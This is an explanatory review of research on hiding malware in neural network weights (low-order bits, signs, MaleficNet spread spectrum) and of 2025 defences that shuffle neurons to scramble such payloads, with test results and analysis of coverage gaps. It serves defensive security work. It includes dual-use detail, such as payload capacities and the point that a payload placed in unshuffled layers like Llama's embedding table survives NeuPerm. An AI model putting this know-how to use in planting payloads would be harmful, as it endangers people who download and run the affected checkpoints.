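# Hidden payloads in neural network weights and defences that reorder neurons

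## How can model weights carry hidden data, and why can neurons be reordered?

A trained neural network is stored mostly as a long file of numbers, called weights. Someone who controls the file can hide other data in the weights, including malware, and the network will still work much as before. Security researchers call malware hidden inside an innocent-looking carrier stegomalware, after steganography, the practice of concealing that a message exists. Photographs and documents were the usual carriers until about 2020, when researchers showed that network weights can also hide malware and can hold far more data.

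*Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) and *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) both propose shuffling a network's neurons as a defence. The shuffle scrambles any data encoded in their original order without changing the network's outputs. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge the "obvious limitation" that an attacker may choose a network that does not permit such shuffling. How serious this is depends on where the data is hidden and why the shuffle doesn't harm the network.

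### Weights, checkpoints and their suppliers

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a separate weight, adds up the results and one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are good enough, and the weights and biases normally stay fixed after that.

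A layer with m neurons and n inputs therefore has m(n + 1) adjustable numbers. Mainstream software has long stored each one as a 32-bit floating-point number, which takes four bytes. Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, used an image classifier with one layer of 4,096 neurons, each with 6,400 inputs. That layer's roughly 26 million numbers take up more than half of the 178 MB file. Language models are much larger. Gilkarov and Dubin give the size of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, as roughly 140 GB, compared with about 3 MB for an ordinary JPEG photograph.

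A checkpoint is a file that holds a trained network's weights. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch. An early Llama model with 65 billion weights took about 21 days to train on 2,048 high-end processors. So most people download a checkpoint, often from a public hub such as Hugging Face, where almost anyone can upload one.

*StegoNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) set out the threat model that later work has largely kept. An untrusted supplier trains a network, or takes someone else's, hides a payload in the weights and publishes the checkpoint. The user cares mainly about how well the model performs, and runs it behind a firewall with anti-malware tools. Once the model is in use, the supplier cannot communicate with the user's machine. So the altered network has to perform as well as a clean one, and the file has to get past the scanners.

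Liu and colleagues assumed that the user had no expertise in machine learning. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, drop that restriction because experts download checkpoints too, but they assume that the user runs the model exactly as delivered, without fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or quantising it (storing its weights with fewer bits). This assumption is substantial because both operations alter the weights, which defeats several of the hiding methods described below.

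A network multiplies and adds its weights but never executes them, so a payload hidden in them does nothing unless a separate routine, the extractor, reads it out. Wang and colleagues assumed that a program already on the user's device would do this. Loading a checkpoint in an unsafe file format can also run code that the supplier put in the file. The supplier normally has to finalize the extractor's design before the user receives the model, so the design can rely only on what was known at that time.

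### Three ways of hiding data in weights

The simplest method hides data in the bits that least affect each weight's value. OpenMined's *Neural Networks as Steganographic Vehicles* explains it by comparison with images. An image file often stores each colour value in eight bits, and changing the last one alters the picture too little for the eye to notice, so a sender can use those last bits to spell out a message. Weights have even more spare bits. A 32-bit floating-point number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the remaining digits. *EvilModel 2.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a weight of about −0.01176. Whatever its last sixteen bits are changed to, the value stays between −0.01172 and −0.01178, within half a per cent of the original.

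Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, tested how much of each weight can be overwritten before accuracy suffers. They were concerned with privacy rather than malware, because a supplier of malicious training code could use the finished model to smuggle out a customer's private data. They overwrote the lowest 18 to 22 bits of every weight in a range of image and text classifiers, and accuracy fell by at most 0.17 percentage points. One text classifier carried about 57 million hidden bits, enough to store 70 per cent of its own training documents in compressed form. On a ten-class image task, however, accuracy dropped sharply when they overwrote more than 20 bits per weight.

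Liu and colleagues used the method to hide malware. They counted between 16 and 21 spare bits per weight in four common image models, and 47 MB of one 96 MB model was spare. Compressed models had less spare capacity. In one that stored its weights in eight bits, a payload of 0.36 MB cut accuracy from 70.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

A year later Wang and colleagues overwrote nearly all of each chosen weight, keeping just enough to preserve its rough size. They fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB classifier with an accuracy loss of less than 1 per cent. In a follow-up study with 550 altered models, they raised the payload to 48.52 per cent of the file. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) points out that low-order bits can be overwritten without first searching for unimportant weights. By that reasoning, any model that uses many bits for each weight has room for hidden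 data.

A supplier can also hide data in the signs of the weights rather than their digits, with positive and negative standing for the two bit values. Song and colleagues did this during training by adding a penalty that pushed each weight towards the sign needed to encode the message. Most, but not all, of the bits were encoded correctly. Liu and colleagues instead searched an already trained model for weights whose signs matched the payload and recorded their positions. This changes no weights, so the model's accuracy stays the same. However, the method stores at most one bit per weight, and the extractor must carry a different list of positions for each payload. Wang and colleagues judged the list too bulky to be practical.

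A payload can also be stored in the values of weights at chosen positions, instead of in their signs. In one variant, Liu and colleagues searched for weights whose digits nearly matched a piece of the payload and changed them slightly to match. In another, they wrote the payload into selected weights, froze those, and retrained the rest of the network. The second method did not reduce accuracy until the payload reached about 15 per cent of the model's size.

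All these methods are fragile. As Gilkarov and Dubin point out, the designers of StegoNet and EvilModel acknowledged that changing the weights destroys the payload, and adding a little noise or training the model further is enough to do this.

*MaleficNet* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2022) aims to remove that weakness with spread spectrum, a technique from military radio. A spread-spectrum transmitter spreads each bit of a message over a long, noise-like pattern, so faintly that a listener without the pattern hears only noise. *MaleficNet* uses the weights in place of the radio channel, encoding each bit of the payload by slightly raising or lowering many weights according to a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. To recover the bit, the extractor compares the weights with the pattern. Over s weights, the changes add up to a total proportional to s. The original weights are unrelated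 to the pattern, so they mostly cancel out, leaving a remainder that grows only with the square root of s. With enough weights, the extractor can distinguish the bit from this noise. An error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a message can be rebuilt when parts of it arrive wrong, then repairs most of the remaining mistakes.

Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Trust Your Model?*, tested an extended version with twelve real malware samples of 0.02 to 1.88 MB. When the model had ample capacity for the payload, accuracy on image tasks fell by at most about two percentage points. Close to the capacity limit, accuracy fell quickly. In a model with seven million weights, it dropped by 0.9 points with the smallest sample and by almost ten with a sample four times as large. None of 32 anti-malware engines flagged the altered files. Hitaj and colleagues also report that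 the payload survives fine-tuning and pruning, the removal of weights that contribute little. In a second threat model, where many parties train one shared model by sending in updates, they found that a single dishonest participant could plant a payload in one round.

### Attacks so far

These are laboratory results. Wood and Stringer say that research has shown payloads can be hidden in weights, but that real attacks using compromised models have so far typically hidden them in code and data outside the weights.

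Related threats are better documented. Wood and Stringer describe compromised models on Hugging Face and attacks through trusted software packages. For the latter, they cite a suspected incident disclosed in March 2026 by the makers of liteLLM, a library for calling language models. OWASP, a software-security organisation, lists supply-chain compromise among its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Stegomalware has also done harm in older carriers, such as images. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe SyncCrypt, which spread through emails posing as court orders and fetched an image with malware inside it. Only one of 58 antivirus products tested caught it. They also mention Daserf, an espionage tool aimed at Japanese companies, which hid its configuration files similarly.

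Attackers have probably preferred other hiding places because a supplier who can already get an extractor to run on the victim's machine has simpler options than hiding the payload in the weights. Wood and Stringer count the complicated extraction step as a weakness of both MaleficNet and their own method. However, the record contains only attacks that somebody noticed, and payloads are hidden in weights to escape notice. Defenders have reason to treat the threat as plausible and, on present evidence, uncommon.

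### Position matters to the extractor but not to the network

Whether data is hidden in low-order bits, signs or spread signals, the extractor finds it by position. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a checkpoint stores its arrays of weights in a fixed order from the input layer to the output layer. The supplier treats each array as one long row of numbers and divides the payload among the layers, and the extractor later follows the same order. In sign-matching, the extractor uses a list of positions. In MaleficNet, it compares the weights with a secret pattern of signs, and a weight compared with the sign meant for its neighbour adds noise instead of signal. MaleficNet's redundancy copes with small changes in the weights' values, but both 2025 defences cause a different kind of damage by moving weights without changing their values.

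The network's own computation depends much less on where each weight is stored. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Some of these changes rescale weights. For example, doubling all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias in a ReLU network, then halving its outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged because the two factors cancel. A permutation symmetry is a parameter symmetry that only reorders neurons in an ordinary layer, or the comparable units in image networks and language models, which are called channels, heads and experts.

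A small network with two inputs, three hidden neurons, one output and no biases shows the effect. Its first weight matrix, W₁ = [[1, 2], [3, −1], [0, 4]], has one row per hidden neuron, and its second, W₂ = [2, 1, −1], has one entry per hidden neuron. For the input x = (1, 1), the hidden neurons compute 1 + 2 = 3, 3 − 1 = 2 and 0 + 4 = 4. All three values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 2·3 + 1·2 − 1·4 = 4. We now put the rows of W₁ in the order 3, 1, 2 and reorder the entries of W₂ the same way.

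| Place in the layer | Original weights in | Original weight out | New weights in | New weight out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | 0, 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 3, −1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 4 | −1 | 3, −1 | 1 |

The hidden neurons now compute 4, 3 and 2, and the output is −1·4 + 2·3 + 1·2, which is 4 again because it is the same sum with its terms in another order. Reordering also leaves the output unchanged when ReLU sets a negative value to zero. For x = (0, 1), this happens to one hidden neuron, and both versions output 0.

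In the file, however, all six positions in W₁ now hold different numbers. Flattened, W₁ was 1, 2, 3, −1, 0, 4 and is now 0, 4, 1, 2, 3, −1. An extractor that reads the first piece of a payload from the first position will get a number that was originally stored elsewhere. Each neuron's two weights are still side by side, so an attacker who could recognise a pair might work out its original position.

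The general argument takes one line. Write the network as W₂ s(W₁x), where s is ReLU or any other function that acts on each entry separately and in the same way. Let P be a permutation matrix, a square grid of zeros with a single 1 in every row and every column. Multiplying W₁ by P on the left reorders its rows. The transpose Pᵀ undoes the reordering, so PᵀP is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The reordered network has the weights PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ, and its output is

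W₂Pᵀ s(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP s(W₁x) = W₂ s(W₁x).

The first equality holds because s does the same thing to every entry, so shuffling the entries before or after applying it gives the same result. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity. If the hidden layer has biases, they have to move with their neurons. The same reasoning applies to channels in an image network, where reordering one layer's output channels means reordering the next layer's weights to match. If s treated the neurons differently from one another, the first equality might not hold and the symmetry could fail.

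In exact arithmetic, the reordered network gives the same outputs as the original. But computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a sum, and the two networks' outputs may differ very slightly.

Researchers knew about this property before anyone thought of using it as a defence. Wood and Stringer trace earlier uses in watermarking, where an owner marks a model to prove ownership, and in studies comparing separately trained networks, which often reach much the same solution apart from the order of their neurons.

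A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, a number that grows very fast with n. Three neurons have 3! = 3·2·1 = 6. Someone guessing the order with no other information faces log₂(n!) bits of uncertainty, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. Three neurons give 2.6 bits, and 58 neurons give more than the 256 bits of a strong encryption key. For large n, the total is roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n, and Wood and Stringer calculate 43,250 bits for 4,096 neurons. If layers can be reordered independently, their bits add up. The language model Mistral 7B has 32 blocks, each with an inner layer of 14,336 neurons, for a total of about 5.67 million bits across those layers.

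These totals are for blindly guessing the complete order, but an attacker doesn't always need the complete order. If a payload sits entirely in one neuron's incoming weights, only that neuron's new position matters, and one position among 4,096 amounts to 12 bits. The guess also doesn't have to be blind if the contents of the weights reveal their original positions.

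## How does reordering neurons destroy a payload, and how well does it work?

Before 2025, a defender who wanted to ruin a possible payload had to change the values of the weights. Dubin (2023), in *Disarming Attacks Inside Neural Network Models*, did this for payloads in low-order bits by altering those bits at random or quantising the model. Random changes do not work against MaleficNet. Hitaj and colleagues, who designed it, thought that quantisation might work, but they did not test it and doubted that ordinary users would make the effort. They also considered distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one. The new network would not contain the payload, but producing it takes about as many resources as training from scratch.

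A defender who can't tell which checkpoints carry payloads has to treat all of them, so the treatment must not harm a clean model. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues rejected adding or removing layers because it would probably reduce accuracy. It might also disrupt an extractor, but one that can recognise pieces of its payload would skip any new layers. They concluded that a defence had to change the weights a great deal without changing the network's function. Permutation symmetry makes this possible, and the two 2025 defences use it in different ways.

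### Shuffling a layer and restoring its output

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues treat every layer separately. A layer with weights W and biases b turns its input x into y = Wx + b. The defence draws a random permutation P, replaces W with PW and b with Pb, and adds an operation after the layer that applies the reverse permutation Pᵀ. The layer then computes

Pᵀ(PWx + Pb) = PᵀP(Wx + b) = Wx + b = y.

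The inserted reordering step is the operation that applies Pᵀ. In the three-neuron network of the previous section, shuffling the first layer made its neurons compute 4, 3 and 2 instead of 3, 2 and 4. The reordering step would restore the original order before the values reached the second layer, so that layer could keep its weights of 2, 1 and −1.

The method works the same way for the convolutional layers of image networks. These layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces one channel, a map of where its pattern appears. The defence shuffles the filters and then restores the original order of the channels, so nothing else in the network has to be adjusted. The method can therefore handle residual connections, which add a layer's input to a later output. This addition matches entries by position, so both must be in the same order.

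However, the inserted steps slow down the model every time it runs. They also contain the reverse of every shuffle, so the running model has all the information needed to undo the defence. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the permutation, and they did not test an extractor that looks for it in the running model.

They considered a version with less overhead, which shuffles one layer, adjusts the following layers to match and needs only one reordering step at the end. They judged it less safe because an attacker could write an extractor that tries several permutations. Blind guessing would be impractical, since even the narrowest layers of the networks they tested have 64 channels, which can be ordered in about 2^296 ways. The concern is stronger if a single permutation governs many layers, because an attacker who worked it out once could then restore all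 of them.

### Shuffling one layer and compensating in the next

Gilkarov and Dubin developed the compensating approach into NeuPerm, which draws a separate permutation for each place in the network that allows one and adds nothing to the running model. For two consecutive ordinary layers, it reorders the first layer's neurons and adjusts the second layer to match, as in the worked example in the previous section. The defender can then discard the permutation.

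A convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional array of n filters, each with a k × k grid for each of m input channels. NeuPerm reorders the filters of the first layer and the input channels of the second. Many image networks have a batch normalisation layer between the two that rescales each channel using numbers stored for that channel, and these numbers must be reordered with the channels.

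The inserted reordering step restores the original order of every layer's inputs, so each neuron's incoming weights stay together in the same sequence and only the neuron's position in the layer changes. NeuPerm shuffles the rows of a layer in the middle of a chain by that layer's own permutation and the columns by the previous layer's, so the order of the weights within each row changes too.

Language models need a further rule for attention blocks, the parts that let each word draw on information from the words before it. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. The block joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix. If the part of that matrix belonging to head i is Oᵢ, the block computes

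head₁O₁ + head₂O₂ + … + headₕOₕ.

The order of the terms doesn't change the sum, so NeuPerm can shuffle the heads as long as each Oᵢ moves with its head. In Llama models, several sets of "query" weights share one set of "key" and "value" weights, and NeuPerm moves each group as a unit.

The other half of each Llama block is a variation on an ordinary pair of layers. In Wood and Stringer's description, two matrices receive the same input, the block multiplies their outputs together entry by entry, and a third matrix processes the result. A defence that reorders the neurons must apply the same permutation to the first two matrices, so that the same pairs of entries are still multiplied, and adjust the third matrix to compensate.

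NeuPerm cannot reorder every layer. Where a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, as in f(x) = CONV₂(CONV₁(x) + x), shuffling only the output of CONV₁ would add mismatched entries. Gilkarov and Dubin therefore shuffle only the inner layers of such blocks, which leaves part of most networks untouched. They mention a workaround, a special layer that permutes its input, which would do the same job as the inserted reordering step, but they warn that it might slow the model down.

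### Why error correction cannot repair the damage

MaleficNet payloads survive small changes to nearly every weight in a model, but they do not survive a change of order. As an invented example, suppose a supplier spreads one bit over 10,000 weights, raising or lowering each by one unit according to the secret pattern, and the original weights are typically about 20 units in size. When the extractor compares the weights with the pattern, the hidden changes add up to 10,000 units. The original weights mostly cancel, leaving a background of about 20 × √10,000 = 2,000 units, so the bit is easy to read.

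If a defender adds random noise of about 10 units to every weight, ten times the size of the hidden change, that noise mostly cancels too. The background grows only to about √(20² + 10²) × 100, or 2,240 units, while the signal stays at 10,000.

Shuffling instead leaves the background at about 2,000 units but pairs each weight with a sign intended for another, which is correct only about half the time. The 10,000 contributions then mostly cancel, leaving a total of roughly 100 units, positive or negative. This is far below the background, so the extractor's reading of the bit is close to random.

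An error-correcting code can rebuild a message when a limited share of its bits are wrong. When a random half are wrong, no code can recover the message, because the received bits hold no information about it. If every bit were wrong, the extractor could still recover the bits by flipping them all. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe the result of reordering as a codeword error rate of 100 per cent, meaning every block of the encoded message fails to decode.

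The example also shows why a partial shuffle may fail. If 40 per cent of the weights stay where they were, they contribute 4,000 units against a background of 2,000, and the extractor misreads only about 2 per cent of the bits, which an error-correcting code can repair. If 10 per cent stay, the extractor misreads nearly a third of the bits, and correcting that many errors would take a great deal of redundancy.

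### Tests on image classifiers

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested their defence on ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, in its five standard sizes, from ResNet18 (18 layers) to ResNet152 (152 layers). They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and used MaleficNet to embed payloads of 100, 1,024 and 10,240 bytes. They then applied their shuffle, pruning or retraining, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained and whether the payload survived intact.

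The shuffle corrupted the payload in every network, at every payload size, with no loss of accuracy. Neither of the rival treatments came close.

| Treatment | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 100%, corrupted | 100%, corrupted | 100%, corrupted | 100%, corrupted | 100%, corrupted |
| Pruning half the weights | 100%, intact | 100%, intact | 99%, intact | 97%, intact | 99%, intact |
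| Pruning 75% | 93%, intact | 93%, intact | 76%, corrupted | 79%, corrupted | 79%, corrupted |
| Pruning 95% | 22%, intact | 13%, corrupted | 13%, corrupted | 13%, corrupted | 13%, corrupted |
| Retraining for 50 epochs | 100%, intact | 99%, intact | 99%, corrupted | 99%, intact | 99%, intact |

*Percentages give the share of the original accuracy that remained; "intact" and "corrupted" refer to the payload.*

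Pruning corrupted payloads only at levels that also badly damaged the classifier. In the three larger networks, the payload was corrupted once 75 per cent of the weights had been removed, which also reduced accuracy by more than a fifth. In ResNet18, the payload was still intact after Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues had removed 95 per cent of the weights, which left the network nearly useless.

Retraining kept accuracy at 97 per cent or more of the original but rarely destroyed the payload. The researchers tried 1, 5, 25 and 50 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Of the 20 combinations of network and training length, only ResNet50 at 50 epochs lost its payload. Smaller and larger networks kept theirs after 50 epochs, so this looks like an isolated case rather than the point at which retraining starts to work.

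The largest payload in this experiment was about half the size of the smallest real malware sample that Hitaj and colleagues had used. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested only ResNets, arguing that neither the attack nor the defence depends on the architecture. The algebra supports them on preserving the network's function, but the amount of computation required may well differ in other architectures.

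The inserted reordering steps slowed ResNet18 by 26 per cent, ResNet34 by 35 per cent, ResNet50 by 41 per cent, ResNet101 by 45 per cent and ResNet152 by 48 per cent. This slowdown applies to every image the model processes, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues accept that it may be too much for systems that have to respond in real time. Shuffling the weights and attaching the steps took between 70 and 356 milliseconds, but this happens only once, when the model loads.

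### Tests with real malware and a language model

Gilkarov and Dubin used larger payloads and a wider range of networks. They took nine malware samples from a public collection, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. They used MaleficNet's own code to embed the samples in four image classifiers (DenseNet121, ResNet50, ResNet101 and VGG11), trained on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some samples were too big for some networks, which left 46 altered classifiers. The researchers also embedded all nine samples in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

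They judged success by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the hidden signal with the background. Following the MaleficNet researchers, they took a ratio below 1 to mean that extraction fails. The Stuxnet results are typical of the ImageNet classifiers and the language model.

| Model carrying Stuxnet | Before treatment | After adding slight noise | After NeuPerm |
|---|---|---|---|
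| DenseNet121 | 5.1 | 5.1 | −8.7 |
| ResNet50 | 1.9 | 1.9 | −20.9 |
| ResNet101 | 5.4 | 5.4 | −15.6 |
| VGG11 | 7.7 | 7.7 | −42.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 7.5 | −1.7 |

NeuPerm pushed the signal-to-noise ratio below zero for every malware sample in all five models. Gilkarov and Dubin do not say what scale they used, but it is probably logarithmic, because a plain ratio of two strengths cannot be negative. On a logarithmic scale, a value below zero means that the signal is weaker than the noise.

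Llama ended much closer to the threshold, between −0.9 and −2.1, than the image classifiers, which ended between −8.7 and −56.1. NeuPerm moves a smaller share of the weights in Llama than in any of the classifiers, and the weights that stay in place can still contribute signal.

A signal-to-noise ratio is also only indirect evidence that a payload is gone. In 2026, Wood and Stringer tested this more directly by trying to extract payloads from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. They made five MaleficNet embeddings in each of several parts of the model and applied 20 random shuffles to each. NeuPerm's permutations destroyed the payload in all 100 trials on the ordinary layers inside the model's blocks, but were less reliable elsewhere.

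### Effects on accuracy

The accuracy tests mainly check for rounding errors and software bugs. Gilkarov and Dubin ran each test ten times. Three of the four classifiers scored exactly the same on ImageNet before and after the shuffle. The fourth, VGG11, went from 69.046 to 69.044 per cent, a difference of one image in the 50,000-image test set.

Llama's score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about short passages, went from 18.09 to 18.01, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. This is only weak evidence that the model was undamaged, because the test was a poor measure of damage to this model. Adding a moderate amount of random noise raised the average score to 22.0, which is unlikely to reflect a real improvement.

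Wood and Stringer used a fuller shuffle than NeuPerm's and compared outputs more closely, checking how often the original and shuffled models ranked the same token (a word or piece of a word) as most likely to come next. In TinyLlama, at its usual 16-bit precision, the two models agreed at 98.7 per cent of positions in the worst of five trials. A mild form of quantisation that many people use routinely, storing each weight in about eight bits, gave 97.6 per cent. At 32-bit precision, agreement between the original and shuffled models rose to 100 per cent, so the small differences at 16 bits come from rounding, as the theory predicts.

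The results for Mistral 7B were more mixed. The shuffled model's top choice matched the original's slightly more often, 98.6 per cent of the time compared with 98.4 per cent for the quantised model's. But its predicted probabilities moved further from the original's overall. For the worst shuffle, the distance by the usual measure was almost twice that of the quantised model. Both distances were small enough that a user would be unlikely to notice.

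### The trouble with adding noise

Adding random noise is the simplest alternative to NeuPerm, since it requires no knowledge of the network's structure. Gilkarov and Dubin tested noise at four strengths. At a standard deviation of 0.0001, the ImageNet classifiers lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, but the signal-to-noise ratio of every payload was unchanged to one decimal place. At 0.001, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.8 to 48.8 per cent, while the other three classifiers lost less than half a percentage point. At 0.01, the accuracy of both ResNets fell to about 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

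Of the noise strengths tested, only a standard deviation of 0.1 disrupted the MaleficNet payload, and it also reduced all four classifiers to chance accuracy.

Gilkarov and Dubin's pruning results differ greatly from those of Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues. Removing just 1 per cent of the weights cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.8 to 55.4 per cent, and removing 5 per cent cut it to 0.8 per cent. In Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' tests, ResNet50 kept 99 per cent of its accuracy after losing half its weights. Some of the gap arises because ImageNet is a harder task than CIFAR-10, but the choice of weights to remove probably matters more. Pruning normally removes the smallest weights, so repeating it on the same model removes the same ones each time. Gilkarov and Dubin's pruned Llama scores varied widely across the ten runs, which suggests that they removed weights at random. If so, their figures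 make pruning look more harmful than it has to be. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' ResNet tests are better evidence against pruning as a defence, because moderate pruning did little harm to the classifiers and still failed to remove the payload.

### How much has to move

Both teams tested partial shuffles. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did so because shuffling fewer layers requires fewer inserted reordering steps, which makes the model faster. They tried proportions from 1 to 95 per cent and found that shuffling about 25 per cent of the weights was enough to destroy the payload in the larger ResNets, while the smaller ones typically needed about 75 per cent. Gilkarov and Dubin tested how well NeuPerm works when it can shuffle only part of a network. On average across their altered classifiers, moving up to 40 per cent of the weights did not fully disrupt MaleficNet, but moving more did.

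The figures are hard to reconcile exactly because one team measured how much of the payload survived and the other measured signal strength, with different payloads in different networks. An average over many networks can also hide a wide spread, like the one Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues found between small and large ResNets.

Neither threshold is a safe target. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to reconstruct a partly corrupted payload, and recommend shuffling as much as the running time allows. Both thresholds also come from payloads that MaleficNet had spread through the network without regard to the defence. A supplier who knew which layers a defender usually leaves alone could put the whole payload there, and it would stay intact even if the defender moved 90 per cent of the other weights.

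### Claims to be first

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues call their method the first effective countermeasure to state-of-the-art stegomalware in neural networks. Gilkarov and Dubin write that, as far as they know, nobody had disrupted MaleficNet before. The first version of the Torpmann-Hagen paper appeared in September 2025. NeuPerm appeared in October and does not cite it, so the two teams probably worked independently. Gilkarov and Dubin have a good claim to the first tests on a language model.

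Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues published their data and instructions for repeating the experiments. Gilkarov and Dubin released the code for their accuracy tests but not for their payload tests, because those tests build on MaleficNet code that is not theirs. A patent application covers NeuPerm, and its licence allows only unmodified, non-commercial use, so a company wanting to adopt the method would need permission or its own legal advice.

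Before either 2025 paper appeared, *Find the Lady* (2024) treated neuron reordering as a threat to watermarks hidden in a network's weights. It also proposed a countermeasure called re-synchronisation, which works out the original order of the shuffled neurons so that the watermark can be read again. Neither 2025 team tested its defence against an extractor that tries to recover the original order, and every payload they destroyed belonged to an attacker who expected that order to stay the same.

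## Which weights does reordering fail to protect?

NeuPerm can scramble a payload only if it moves the weights that hold the payload. The share of a model's weights that a defence can move is called its coverage. In four of the five models that Gilkarov and Dubin tested, NeuPerm left between an eighth and two-fifths of the weights in place.

| Model | Weights | Weights NeuPerm moves | Coverage | Weights left in place |
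|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 8 million | 6.1 million | 76% | 1.9 million |
| ResNet50 | 25 million | 20 million | 80% | 5 million |
| ResNet101 | 44.5 million | 39.6 million | 88% | 4.9 million |
| VGG11 | 132.9 million | 132.9 million | 100% | almost none |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.5 billion | 889 million | about 60% | about 610 million |

VGG11 is a plain chain of layers, so nearly all of its weights belong to a pair of layers that NeuPerm can shuffle. The biases of its output layer must stay in order because each output stands for a particular class, but there are only 1,000 of them. The other four models have connections that skip layers, and these account for most of the gaps in protection.

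### Residual connections and embeddings

Each block in ResNet50 and ResNet101 has three convolutional layers in a row, with a residual connection around them. NeuPerm shuffles the channels between the first and second layers and between the second and third, which is enough to move weights in all three. It never reorders the channels that run from block to block, so it can't move weights in layers that touch only those channels. These are the network's first layer, its last layer, and a few layers on the residual connections that change the number of channels. Both networks have the same layers of this kind, so about 5 million weights stay in place in each. NeuPerm moves a larger share of the weights in ResNet101 only because that network has more blocks.

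In DenseNet121, NeuPerm again shuffles only the channels inside small groups of layers. It does not shuffle the transition layers between the main blocks or the final classification layer.

Most of the weights that reordering fails to protect in Llama are in the embedding table at the start of the model and the output layer at the end. The embedding table has one row for each token, which holds the vector of numbers that represents that token. The output layer turns the final vector into a score for every token. The embedding table's rows have to stay in order because the software that splits text into tokens refers to them by number. Its columns could move in principle, but this would change the order of the entries in every vector that enters the first block.

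In a plain chain of layers, the next layer could compensate for a reordering, but language models don't allow this. Verma and Elbayad (2024) explain why in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*. To combine separately trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, they had to work out which reorderings leave a transformer's function intact. Each transformer block has two residual connections, one around the attention part and one around the ordinary layers, so an unbroken series of additions links the embedding table to the output layer. The two sides of each addition have to match, so every layer that reads from this series or adds to it has to use the same order. *GradMetaNet* (2025), which presents a network for learning from other networks' gradients, calls this "symmetry tying".

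Reordering the embedding table requires a global permutation, which the defender carries consistently through every layer. NeuPerm uses only local permutations, each confined to a single layer or block, so it cannot reorder the embedding table.

A defender can also avoid the problem by adding operations to the running model. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) lets layers have different orders by putting a permutation on each residual connection, which normally passes its input along unchanged. The reordering step that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues insert would also work, but their published algorithm shuffles only convolutional and ordinary layers. A defender would have to extend it to cover embedding tables and the stored numbers in normalisation layers.

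### Payloads that fit in the gaps

Gilkarov and Dubin point out that NeuPerm leaves a payload intact if the supplier hides all of it in weights that NeuPerm does not move. Assuming for simplicity that the supplier hides one bit in each weight, this is possible if the payload has no more bits than the model has unmoved weights.

An attacker can easily meet this condition. At one bit per weight, the unmoved weights of ResNet50 can hold about 0.6 MB and those of Llama-3.2-1B about 76 MB. The largest malware sample that Hitaj and colleagues embedded was 1.88 MB. Actual capacity depends on the hiding method. Low-order bits can hold more data, but noise easily destroys it. MaleficNet uses many weights for each bit, so the small set of unmoved weights in DenseNet121 would hold far less of a MaleficNet payload than one bit per weight implies. Llama-3.2-1B still has enough unmoved weights to be a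 serious problem.

Gilkarov and Dubin advise users to make sure a model contains at least one large layer that NeuPerm can shuffle. By their own condition, this isn't enough, because a supplier can hide a payload in the other layers.

### A bound that assumes too much

For payloads too large to fit in the gaps, Gilkarov and Dubin derive an upper limit on S, the probability that an attacker recovers the whole payload:

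S ≤ d^L + exp(−2[(1 − δ) − d]²L), provided that d < 1 − δ.

L is the number of payload bits that don't fit in the unmoved weights and so must go in weights that NeuPerm can move. The symbol d describes how likely a bit is to stay in place. In a layer with n neurons, channels or heads, a random shuffle leaves any given one in its original place with probability 1/n, and d is the largest value of 1/n among the layers that NeuPerm shuffles, which comes from the layer with the fewest movable units. The symbol δ is the share of wrong bits that the attacker's error-correcting code can repair, which is less than one half.

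The proof uses the number of bits that are still in their original positions after the shuffle. This number is at most dL on average, and the attacker is supposed to need at least (1 − δ)L. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities, gives an upper bound of exp(−2t²/L) on the chance that such a count exceeds its average by t or more. Here t is at least [(1 − δ) − d]L, and substituting this gives the second term of the bound. The first term, d^L, is meant to cover a blind guess of the permutation.

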